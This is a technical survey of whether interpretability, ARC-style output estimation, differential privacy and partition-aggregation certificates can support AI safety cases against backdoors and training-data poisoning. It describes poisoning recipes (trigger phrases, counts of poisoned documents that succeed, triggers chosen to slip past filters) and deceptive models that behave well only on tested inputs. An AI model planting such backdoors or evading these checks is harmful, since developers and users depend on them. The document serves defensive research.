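Interpretability researchers mostly study language models by reading the features of a stand-in, a more interpretable network trained to imitate one layer. Ladner and Althoff found that these readings often change when someone rewords the prompt. In their example, a request about culturing a pathogen activates features for pathogens, but a close paraphrase activates features for workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on the features would let the paraphrase through. They measured the overlap between the 20 strongest features before and after rewording, where 1 means no change. For the most fragile of nine stand-ins, built for GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap in the worst layer to 0.27, and a full paraphrase reduced it to 0.05.

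Retraining a GPT-2 stand-in with verification in mind cut the proven limit on how far it could differ from the model by about 90 per cent. Even then, Ladner and Althoff could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that they would survive rewording. Some of the fragility probably comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next token for 21 per cent of the single-synonym changes, and better interpretability can't remove that part.

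These proofs also depend on sampling. The verifier cannot track a set of reworded sentences through the whole model, so at each layer it starts from a new region built around sampled internal states. The proof holds inside that region, but nobody has proved that the internal states for every rewording fall within it. A stand-in that closely approximates its layer may also lack a feature for some dangerous concept.

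In an alignment case, local certificates can make an existing interpretability finding more credible. They are of little use against a hidden trigger, because it would normally be far from any prompt the testers chose.

### Estimates instead of bounds

ARC supported the work on compact proofs but concluded that provable guarantees for large networks are "unworkable as a long-term goal", because it is often extremely hard to prove that a pattern is absent. Gross and colleagues had the same problem with the noise in the attention scores. ARC's 2024 argument used the digits of π as one example. Nobody had proved that a tenth of them are zeros, but one tenth was still the sensible estimate because nobody knew of any pattern that would change it.

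ARC proposes to treat networks the same way, by assuming they have no structure except what someone has pointed out, calculating the result, and revising it if more structure turns up. ARC tried this on the kind of network used for Max-of-4 and got estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

An estimate of this kind is only as good as the search for structure behind it. ARC suggests judging that search by "surprise accounting", which adds up, in bits, the coincidences an explanation relies on and those it leaves unexplained. Its example is a logic circuit that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of eight inputs. With no explanation, the surprise is 256 bits. The final gate is an OR, which gives TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, and noticing this cuts the total to about 107 bits. Noticing that half the circuit is the negation of the other half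 explains every output, for a total of 23 bits.

### Cumulant propagation

ARC's most developed method estimates a network's average output without running the network on any input. Suppose *x* and *y* are independent random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and a unit computes 3*x* + 4*y* and replaces negative results with zero. The sum 3*x* + 4*y* follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 3² + 4² = 25, so a standard formula gives the unit's average output as 5/√(2π), or about 1.99.

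The next layer is harder, because the unit's output no longer follows a bell curve. Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution in increasing detail. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Those of third order and above measure departures from a bell curve, and all of them are zero for a perfect one. Cumulant propagation starts with the cumulants of the input and updates them at each step of the network:

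1. When the network multiplies by a weight matrix, an exact rule gives the new cumulants.
2. When the units replace negative values with zero, a series gives the new cumulants approximately, and the method cuts the series off.
3. The method discards most cumulants above a chosen order, *K*, to keep the computation manageable.
4. At the end, the first-order cumulant is the estimate of the average output.

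Discarding the high orders works well when a network is wide and its weights are random, because each unit then adds up many weakly related numbers. Such sums approximately follow a bell curve.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, proved how efficient this approach is for networks made only of MLP layers. For a network of width *n* and fixed depth, sampling needs on the order of *n*²/ε² operations to reach a mean squared error of ε². Their best method needs about *n*/ε² if ε is no larger than about 1/*n*. The theorem assumes polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. At width 256, the best versions were around 1,000 times more efficient than sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more efficient for networks with four.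 With eight layers, they were less efficient than sampling once *K* reached 4.

The proof covers only the method's average error over all random choices of weights, so it gives no error bar for any one network. Training also produces weights that are far from random, so a developer couldn't apply the theorem to a finished model.

### The conjecture, and why trained networks are harder

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out the conjecture behind the programme, the matching sampling principle. Under this principle, every network design has some method that can estimate a network's average behaviour at least as accurately as sampling in about the same time, if given a suitable explanation of the network. The explanation can be no longer than the list of weights, up to a constant factor. The method must be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it may never assume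 that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs and outputs 1 on all hundred that are tested. Sampling gives an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic method with a default estimate of 0 can count only those hundred outputs, so its estimate must be 100/2¹⁰⁰ until an explanation provides a reason to predict 1 on other inputs.

ARC wants this strictness because a deceptive model might behave well on exactly the inputs people test. ARC also hopes that a method that can match sampling on every network will far outperform sampling on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

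Trained networks are harder because training adjusts the weights together. Many small effects that would cancel in a random network can add up, and the high-order cumulants that cumulant propagation discards may be the largest. ARC does not expect the method to work even for a network with one hidden layer if the final weights are chosen adversarially. It reported substantial but incomplete progress on a replacement for that case.

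Inspecting the finished weights may not be enough either. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its outputs. If a network's weights could be scrambled in the same way, no practical analysis of them would succeed. ARC therefore plans to record structure as it forms during training. In June 2026 one of ARC's researchers wrote, in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, that the organisation did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. ARC has also spent little time on real data, such as people's prompts to a chatbot. For now it is running a contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve the estimates for random networks. AIcrowd, its partner in the contest, calls the problem for trained networks "remarkably hard".

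In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who returned that year to lead the organisation, thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation. He gives a "less than 50-50" chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, and about a 10 per cent chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He writes that nobody can yet predict, by analysing how GPT-5.6 works, how often it will solve a simple class of maths problems.

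### What an estimate is worth for rare behaviour

For a model taking a billion actions a year, Buhl and colleagues' limit came to about one catastrophe in 10¹⁶ actions. Sampling would need about 3 × 10¹⁶ tests without a catastrophe to support that limit with 95 per cent confidence. An estimate can reach such small probabilities with far fewer samples. In ARC's example, a catastrophe requires three conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, and about three million samples are enough to estimate it.

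The estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ is so small only because it treats the three conditions as independent. Suppose instead that one hidden trigger, present in one input in a million, switches on all three. Each condition still holds one time in a million, but the probability of catastrophe is now 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher than the estimate. If a reviewer thinks there is even a 1 per cent chance of such a trigger, the overall probability is about 10⁻⁸, and the calculated 10⁻¹⁸ adds almost nothing to it. Independence is the bridging premise here, and it is least secure for a misaligned model, whose parts may well be working together.

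A low average error would not settle the doubt, because guessing zero for a very rare event already gives a tiny squared error, as *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out. Wu and colleagues used a more demanding test, measuring error relative to the true probability. With the computation needed for 5,695 samples, their method had a typical relative error below 30 per cent for events as rare as about one in 570,000. Sampling with that much computation would usually produce no such event. The result is impressive, but the networks were random, so none contained a trigger that training had put there.

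Without a proved error bar, an estimate of how likely a model is to show a given behaviour is more useful for flagging a possible problem than for ruling one out. If the estimate is unexpectedly high, researchers can look for inputs that cause the behaviour and run the model on them to confirm it. How much a low estimate should reassure anyone depends on the method's record with trained models, including models in which researchers have planted rare failures to test it, and no such record exists yet for large models.

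ARC wants developers to train models to lower the estimated probability of catastrophe. This training favours models that are safer, but it also favours models whose danger the estimator misses. The estimator would have to stay accurate during this training, and even a good record on models that weren't trained to lower its estimates would be weak evidence that it could.

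## Differential privacy as a limit on training influence

Tests and local certificates are likely to miss a backdoor planted through training data. Differential privacy limits how much any single training record can affect the model, whatever the record contains, so it doesn't require searching for the backdoor's trigger.

Differential privacy was invented to protect people's data. If a hospital publishes a statistic that would have been much the same without one patient's record, the statistic reveals little about that patient. A record that hardly affects a model also gives an attacker little influence over it. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used this observation to bound the effect of poisoning, the alteration of training data to change a model's behaviour.

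### What the definition promises

Let *M* be a training procedure that makes some random choices. It is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set *E* of possible models,

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε · P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *E*] + δ.

With ε = 0.1, one record can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to about 1.1, and with ε = 2, by up to about 7.4. δ is a small extra allowance for outcomes that break the e^ε limit. The datasets are fixed, as Dong, Roth and Su (2019) stress in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, and the probabilities come only from the random choices in training. The inequality therefore has to hold for the worst record anyone could write.

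*E* can be any set of models, including the set of all models that produce gibberish whenever a prompt contains a certain string. The bound holds even if nobody knows how to recognise such a model from its weights. It also applies to anything computed from the model later, including its answers, its test scores and the results of further training on other data. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) calls this property immunity to post-processing. If the attacker has also tampered with the data for that further training, the developer has to make the later stage private too and add the two stages' ε values.

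### How DP-SGD works

Ordinary training takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, giving the direction to adjust the weights so the model does better on that example. The procedure adds up the gradients, adjusts the weights slightly and takes the next batch. An unusual example can have a very large gradient and change the weights a lot.

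The standard private version is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. In each round it does the following:

1. It builds a batch by including each example with a small probability *q*, independently of the others.
2. It clips each gradient, shrinking any that is longer than a limit *L* to length *L*.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every weight's total, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ*L*.
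4. It moves the weights by the noisy total.

Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, writes the update as

θ_new = θ_old − η(Σ clip(*g*, *L*) + noise),

where θ is the list of weights, each *g* is one example's gradient and η sets the step size. A separate program, called an accountant, works out the total ε and δ for all *T* rounds from *q*, σ and *T*.

Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with one billion weights, for 100,000 rounds, with about 518,000 text sequences in each batch and a noise multiplier σ of about 0.61 (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, *VaultGemma*, 2025). In any one direction, the noise is typically smaller than the largest contribution one sequence can make to the update. The noise alone would therefore give weak protection. But the dataset contains about 13 trillion tokens, or nearly 13 billion sequences, so a given sequence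 enters only about one batch in 25,000, and most of the protection comes from not knowing which batches those were.

### From one record to many

An attacker will usually plant more than one record. Suppose a behaviour has probability *p* when none of the poisoned records is present. Adding one of them raises the probability to at most e^ε*p* + δ. Adding another multiplies that figure by e^ε and adds δ again, which gives e^(2ε)*p* + e^ε δ + δ. After *k* records,

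P(behaviour) ≤ e^(*k*ε) *p* + δ(e^(*k*ε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

Ma and colleagues prove an equivalent result for the attacker's average success, however the attacker measures it. If δ is zero, an attacker needs at least (ln τ)/ε records to multiply a probability by τ. By this formula, the imagined coding assistant's guarantee that ten examples could at most double any probability would require an ε of about 0.07.

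VaultGemma's ε is much larger. Sinha and colleagues report ε of at most 2.0 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Their accounting compares training with a sequence to training with that sequence blanked out, which is the comparison needed to bound the effect of poisoning. Suppose a backdoor had a one-in-a-million chance of appearing without poisoning. The upper bound on its probability rises to 2.2 per cent with five poisoned sequences and 16 per cent with six. With seven, the bound is 120 per cent, so it no longer limits the probability.

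A lower starting probability would help only a little. Even if *p* were zero, the accumulated δ would exceed 1 at 13 sequences.

The bound also depends on *p*, which the developer has to estimate separately. Showing by experiment that *p* is below one in a million would take about three million training runs on data known to be clean. A developer will therefore have to argue for a value of *p* instead of measuring it, and the argument depends on how the behaviour is described. Clean training is very unlikely to produce a model that switches to German when it sees one particular meaningless string, but it may be quite likely to produce a model that misbehaves on at least one string. If so, *p* for that broader description is already too high for the bound to be useful.

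### Tighter accounting for groups

The simple bound uses only one (ε, δ) pair, although the privacy accountant can compute a whole curve of pairs that DP-SGD satisfies, with a smaller ε at every larger δ. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can matter for a single record. For one privately trained image classifier, the full curve implies that an outcome's probability can rise from 10 per cent to at most 61 per cent. The usual (ε, δ) pair alone would allow a rise to 99.95 per cent.

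They recommend reporting a single number, μ, from a variant called Gaussian differential privacy, which Dong and colleagues introduced. A procedure has this property if telling whether it used a given record is at least as hard as telling, from one random draw, whether a bell curve with standard deviation 1 is centred on 0 or on μ. A behaviour with probability *p* can then rise to at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) + μ),

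where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below *z*. For *k* records, Dong and colleagues proved that *k*μ simply replaces μ.

VaultGemma's reported pair lies on the Gaussian curve with μ of about 0.33. Starting again from one in a million, the two methods compare as follows:

| Poisoned sequences | Simple bound | Gaussian curve, μ = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0007% | 0.0005% |
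| 5 | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| 7 | vacuous | 0.7% |
| 14 | vacuous | 45% |
| 20 | vacuous | 97% |

The right-hand column is an estimate, not a certificate, because many different curves pass through the one pair that Sinha and colleagues published. It may well be too pessimistic. Dong and colleagues proved that the effects of many small private steps combine into something close to a Gaussian curve. A common approximation based on that result, μ ≈ *q*√(*T*(e^(1/σ²) − 1)), gives a μ of only about 0.05 for VaultGemma's training settings. The probability would then be around 1 per cent at 50 sequences and around a half at 100. But Gomez and colleagues warn that such approximations are optimistic, so these figures are not a certificate either.

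Ganesh's method computes the guarantee for a group of records directly from the training settings. For DP-SGD, the result is tight if an observer can see the weights after every round. On a standard image-recognition benchmark, ε for a group grew almost in proportion to the group's size. The usual software, which used a general-purpose rule to convert the guarantee for one record, returned an infinite ε for groups of nine or more.

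### How many records an attacker needs

Real attacks on language models use more records than any of these calculations can cover. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They trained models of each size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes at half and double that ratio. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the training data.

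Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger but write normally otherwise. The researchers measured success by how much less predictable the model's text became after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though those 250 made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens.

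The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. In a third experiment, with a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The researchers studied only simple behaviours and did not test whether backdoors from pre-training survive the safety training that developers apply afterwards.

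The average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them would fill about 410 VaultGemma sequences. Under the simple bound, preventing 410 sequences from raising the probability more than tenfold would require an ε of about 0.006, less than 1/300 of VaultGemma's. Even the optimistic approximation would allow the probability to rise to almost 1.

The proof therefore cannot rule out a 250-document attack on VaultGemma, a size that works on ordinary models. This does not show that the attack would succeed, because Souly and colleagues trained their models without differential privacy. More training data may narrow the gap between the attack sizes the proof covers and those that work, because the number of documents an attacker needs barely changes as the dataset grows, while each record appears in batches less often. With the same batch size, noise and number of rounds, ten times as much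 data would cut μ to about a tenth.

### What counts as one record

The figure of 410 is too low because VaultGemma's guarantee protects individual sequences, whose boundaries don't line up with those of documents. To save computation, Google joined documents end to end and cut the result every 1,024 tokens. A 1,680-token document placed at random in that stream spans two or three sequences, so 250 such documents would span about 660.

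Sinha and colleagues write that the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources, and that the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate. A single web page repeated seven times could therefore corrupt seven sequences, and the simple bound is already vacuous at seven. VaultGemma's guarantee that one sequence can multiply the probability by at most 7.4 therefore does not hold for one document.

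The unit that matters for a safety case is whatever an attacker can control, which might be an author with hundreds of pages or an entire source. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of the tokens taken from Wikipedia. Every website that copies a poisoned page also adds to *k* without further effort by the attacker. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues, 2025) makes the similar point about privacy that, when records are related, one person's information can have more effect than a guarantee for single records allows.

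Developers can choose a larger unit than the sequence, such as the author. They would clip the combined gradient of everything one author wrote, so an author with 250 poisoned pages would count as one record. They would need to know who wrote what, which is hard for text from the open web and much easier for examples bought from named contractors, and an attacker with 250 accounts would still count as 250 authors.

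### The cost in quality and computation

Clipping and noise make models worse. Sinha and colleagues compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 1.5 billion weights:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
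| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

They put private training about five years behind ordinary training.

Differentially private training also takes a great deal of computation. Across a billion weights, the noise in each round adds up to a vector about 19,000 times as long as the largest contribution from any one sequence, so the model can learn what the examples have in common only if the batches are enormous. VaultGemma's 100,000 rounds processed about 53 trillion tokens, equivalent to four passes through the dataset, on 2,048 of Google's specialised chips. An ordinary model of this size would need 20 billion tokens by the rule that Souly and colleagues used, 20 tokens per weight, although developers often train small models for much longer.

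VaultGemma was the largest open model trained privately from the start when Google released it. Work at larger scales has concentrated on fine-tuning. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for private training, reports private fine-tuning of models with several billion weights on thousands of machines, but its example of private pre-training is still VaultGemma. Private fine-tuning takes much less compute, but the guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data, so it would not cover a backdoor from the pre-training data.

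Private fine-tuning can make a model's factual claims less accurate. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, some of which covered AI topics more recent than GPT-J's original training data. They then had the model write articles on those topics and checked the claims against Wikipedia. After fine-tuning without privacy, 37.7 per cent of the claims were correct. The share fell to 33.8 per cent at ε = 16 and 31.6 per cent at ε = 8, compared with 32.9 per cent for GPT-J before any fine-tuning. At ε = 8, the model had apparently learned nothing useful about these topics. In a separate experiment, a privately trained model learned a fact only if it appeared several times in the data.

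DP-SGD limits poisoning, but it does not distinguish planted records from useful ones, so it restricts both equally. A developer who tried to make 250 planted documents harmless this way would also make it hard to teach the model anything from 250 useful documents, including a correction to a dangerous behavior that testers had found.

### A failed bound and a failed defence

When the bound exceeds 1, the proof guarantees nothing about the attack, but the noise and clipping may still stop it. Swanberg and colleagues note that DP-SGD has defeated the best attempts to reconstruct training data even with ε between 100 and a billion, values at which the worst-case guarantee is meaningless. However, those attackers had to recover whole records from limited information. A poisoner is in a much stronger position because they write the records themselves.

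The most relevant measurements come from Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *Amulet*, a software library for testing defences. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model with three billion weights, to classify 67,349 short texts from film reviews as positive or negative. In the poisoned examples they inserted the meaningless word "cf" and assigned the label that they wanted the trigger to produce. They then measured how often the trigger worked on new texts:

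| Poisoned examples | Ordinary training | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Private training almost eliminated the backdoor at 67 examples, about halved its success at 673 and had no effect at 3,367. It reduced the model's accuracy on clean texts by at most 2.0 percentage points at ε = 8 and 7.6 at ε = 1.

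Waheed and colleagues say the pattern follows the group-privacy bound. Protection does weaken as *k* grows, as the bound predicts, but the bound cannot explain the numbers. For an outcome with a starting probability of one in a million, the simple bound is vacuous at two records when ε = 8 and at 14 when ε = 1, so it places no limit on the outcome at 67. If the noise behind the guarantee were providing the protection, one would also expect ε = 1 to protect much better than ε = 8, but the two were nearly equal.

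Clipping may better explain the protection against poisoning. It limits how much a few unusual examples can change the model, with or without noise. One earlier study that Waheed and colleagues cite attributed the whole benefit to clipping, and the useful settings had values of ε too large to certify anything. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) reviews similar doubts, including a claim by Jagielski and Oprea that the robustness of DP-SGD may come from settings other than the noise. Another study found that private models could be easier to poison than ordinary ones. Most of this work used small networks or simple statistical models, and the results vary with the attack and the settings.

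A developer who only wants to stop backdoors might therefore do better with clipping alone, or with a defence that has no formal guarantee. Waheed and colleagues also tried ONION, a filter that deletes words a language model flags as out of place. It kept the trigger's success rate between about 7 and 8 per cent at every number of poisoned examples tested, and lowered accuracy by roughly two points. Unlike DP-SGD, ONION depends on what the trigger looks like. It detects odd words such as "cf", so an attacker could try to evade it by choosing a trigger that reads naturally.

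The gap between bound and experiment could also mean that the attacks were weak. Ma and colleagues designed attacks specifically for private training procedures and tested them on small tasks such as predicting wine quality. Poisoning more records made the attacks stronger, but they still fell short of the theoretical limit. Ma and colleagues suggested that either the bound ignores the details of the learning procedure or better attacks exist. Waheed and colleagues used a standard attack not adapted to DP-SGD, so their 2 per cent result applies only to that attack, whereas the bound covers every attack.

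In a safety case, the proved bound can support a claim about a handful of records, provided that the case specifies the privacy unit, justifies its value of *p*, and includes evidence that the developer ran DP-SGD. Cryptographic methods can supply that evidence in some settings. Tests against planted backdoors can support a claim about dozens or hundreds of records, though untested attacks might still succeed. Neither the bound nor the tests limit what a model learns from the dataset as a whole.

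The bound is most useful when an attacker's share of the data is small and known. Suppose the company behind the coding assistant treats each contractor as one record and has reason to think that at most two are malicious. An ε of 0.5 would then limit any increase in the probability of a backdoor to a factor of e, about 2.7, plus a small δ term, however many examples the two contractors wrote. But with only a few dozen contractors, the noise would probably keep the model from learning most of what their examples contain, so the company would need thousands of contractors. If it has to allow for hundreds of poisoned records, a better candidate is a certificate based on dividing the data among many separately trained models.

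## Certified defences against poisoned training data

Differential privacy limits poisoning by reducing every record's effect on a single model. A developer can instead train many models on separate parts of the data and combine their predictions by vote. A poisoned record may then completely corrupt the one model trained on it, but it can change only that model's vote.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

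Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, turned this idea into a certificate for classifiers, which choose one answer from a fixed list. A hash function assigns each training example to one of several groups, called shards. The assignment must depend only on the example itself, because otherwise an attacker could add one example and move thousands of others into different shards. The developer trains a separate model on each shard, and the answer with the most votes becomes the final output. Training must be deterministic, so that the same shard always produces the same model. They ensure this by sorting the examples and fixing the random seeds.

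Adding or deleting one example changes one shard. Assume the worst, that this gives the attacker full control of that shard's model. The most damaging thing the attacker can do is move its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. After *k* changes the lead has fallen by at most 2*k*, so the leading answer is certain to survive if

lead ≥ 2*k* + 1.

Suppose ten shards vote 7 to 3. One change can at worst make the vote 6 to 4, which leaves the answer unchanged, but two changes can produce a tie. The rule therefore certifies the answer against one change, or two if the tie-breaking procedure favours the leading answer. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may be assigned to a different shard.

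This is a deductive proof with no chance of error, and it needs only a count of the votes on the input. It also applies when the developer's data may already be poisoned. If that data differs from the clean version by at most *k* changes, the certificate shows that the clean version would have produced the same answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this covers backdoors too, as long as the attack depends on poisoned training data. When a user enters the trigger, the size of the vote lead on that input shows whether *k* poisoned examples could have decided the answer, and the system can hold answers with close votes for a person to check.

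### The cost in accuracy

Each model learns from only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on two standard image tasks:

| Task | Shards | Accuracy | Changes that at least half the test images survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
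| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | none |

Digits can be learned from very few images. With 3,000 shards, each model trained on about 20 images and was right only half the time, but their vote was right 93 per cent of the time. Using more shards raises the largest possible certificate, which is half the number of shards. On CIFAR-10, however, where the photographs are harder to learn, more shards made the models so inaccurate that the actual certificates shrank.

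This trade-off may be unavoidable. According to the *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if a task takes *n* clean examples to learn, no method can withstand more than roughly *N*/*n* poisoned examples in a dataset of *N*. Nobody has proved this in general, but if it is true, voting among models that learn as efficiently as possible is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

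Trusting part of the training data can improve the results. If an attacker can change only the labels, every model can safely learn from all the images without their labels. Under that assumption, Levine and Feizi reached 89 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 shards and certified at least half the images against 392 false labels.

Another approach is to drop the assumption that one bad example controls a whole shard. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many false labels each shard's model can withstand, then work out the fewest an attacker would need to corrupt enough models to change the ensemble's prediction. With this method, ten shards certified the median CIFAR-10 image against up to 26.5 per cent more false labels than 1,000 shards did under the old assumption.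 However, the exact calculation applies only to false labels and to idealised networks of infinite width.

Other variants change how the models share the data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) trains several models on each example, in a fixed pattern that strengthens the certificate. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) trains on random samples with added noise, which allows it to certify against mixed attacks, such as slight changes to a few training images combined with a small trigger in the test image. All of this work concerns classification.

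### Why generated text needs another certificate

A language model writes one token at a time, and each choice depends on the text so far. The shards' vote on the fourth word of a reply is therefore valid only for the three words that came before it. If the attacker can change the second word, that vote no longer applies, however large the lead was.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) defines two properties to address this. A reply is *stable* if no poisoning within the attacker's budget can change any of its first *L* tokens. The smallest certificate among those tokens holds for all of them, because if the attacker cannot change the first token, the shards vote on the second after the same text as before, and likewise for each later token.

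Stability is a strict requirement, because even a harmless rewording breaks it. A reply is *valid* if the attacker cannot turn it into a particular harmful one. Ghitu and Wicker give the example of cleaning advice, where it makes no difference whether the reply begins with "You" or "To", but it matters a great deal whether it recommends mixing bleach with water or with ammonia.

Their method, Targeted Partition Aggregation, calculates how many changes would make a specific harmful answer win. In the 7–3 vote, two changes might be enough to upset the original answer, but a harmful answer that starts with no votes needs four to win. The attacker does best by taking each vote from whichever answer is ahead. After three changes the count is 4–3–3, and the original answer still leads. The fourth makes it 3–3–4. For a harmful sentence, Ghitu and Wicker give the models the first part and calculate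 how many changes would make the sentence's next token win.

The paper's formula contains a slip that affects soundness. It gives the harmful answer's final vote count, which equals the number of changes only if that answer started with no votes. If the harmful answer were the runner-up in the 7–3 vote, the formula would return five, but three changes would be enough. Anyone relying on these certificates would need to check that the software subtracts the starting votes.

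### Five hundred models choosing a tool

AI agents act by calling tools, such as a program that sends money or edits a file. The number of tools is limited, so it is possible to list every wrong choice. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples covering 150 tools into 500 shards of 100. On each shard they fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights. They treated every valid tool call other than the chosen one as harmful.

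The median certified radius was 249, out of a possible 250. To change the median choice, an attacker would have to make at least 249 changes to the training data, equivalent to 0.5 per cent of the examples. Together, the models picked the right tool 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for OLMo without fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker did not compare this with one model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so the experiment does not show how much sharding reduced accuracy.

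Running the 500 models one after another on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per request instead of 0.3. Running them in parallel would reduce the time but require far more hardware. Ghitu and Wicker also tried fine-tuning only the last three layers, so that the models could share the computation for the earlier layers. This was about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54 per cent and the median radius to 163.

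A radius of 249 means that nearly all 500 models agreed on the median request. That is high agreement for models that had each seen 100 examples, and some of it presumably comes from the pretrained model they all started from, which the certificate does not cover. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes poisoned data from model poisoning, in which the attacker supplies an already corrupted model. If the copy of OLMo had contained a backdoor, all 500 models could have inherited it and voted for the attacker's choice, giving that choice the largest possible lead.

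Extending the certificate to pretraining would require sharding the pretraining data too. The winning answer would need a lead of 501 votes to survive the 250 poisoned documents that were enough for a successful attack in experiments by Souly and colleagues. That would take at least 501 models, even if they all agreed. Splitting the roughly 260 billion tokens used to train the largest models in those experiments into 501 shards would leave about 520 million tokens per shard. By the rule of 20 tokens per weight that Souly and colleagues used, that is enough for a model with only 26 million weights, about a fifth the size of GPT-2 small.

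### Preference training with 20 shards

Developers often fine-tune chat models on people's choices between pairs of replies, to make them more helpful and less harmful. Ghitu and Wicker divided a public dataset of such choices from Anthropic into 20 shards and fine-tuned three models of one to four billion weights. The table gives the average number of tokens covered by each certificate, as a range across the three models:

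| Certificate | 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability, simple vote | 5.8–6.3 | 1.3–2.1 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Stability, with a run-off between the top two tokens | 8.0–8.3 | 3.2–4.5 | 0.8–1.3 |
| Validity, for one named harmful reply | 20–25 | 18–22 | 8–9 |

With the simple vote, a single poisoned example could therefore alter a typical reply after about six tokens. Nine changes is close to the limit for 20 models, because it requires a lead of 19, which they can reach only by voting unanimously.

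The validity figures look better, but they apply only to exact wordings. Ghitu and Wicker took their harmful replies from the dataset, and a poisoned model could give the same dangerous advice in other words. A developer can list 150 tools, but there are too many ways of telling someone to mix bleach with ammonia to list them all.

Ghitu and Wicker also report a stronger result from a collective certificate for groups of 100 prompts, in which the validity certificate still covers at least 21 tokens after nine changes. The attacker must use one poisoned dataset for all the prompts, and so cannot target each of them separately. This certificate suits an attack that must keep succeeding throughout a conversation. But a safety case may have to rule out even a single catastrophic reply, and an average over 100 prompts gives little assurance of that. The theorem as printed also contains an error.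 Its formula counts the prompts that the attacker changes, but the theorem treats that number as the prompts that survive.

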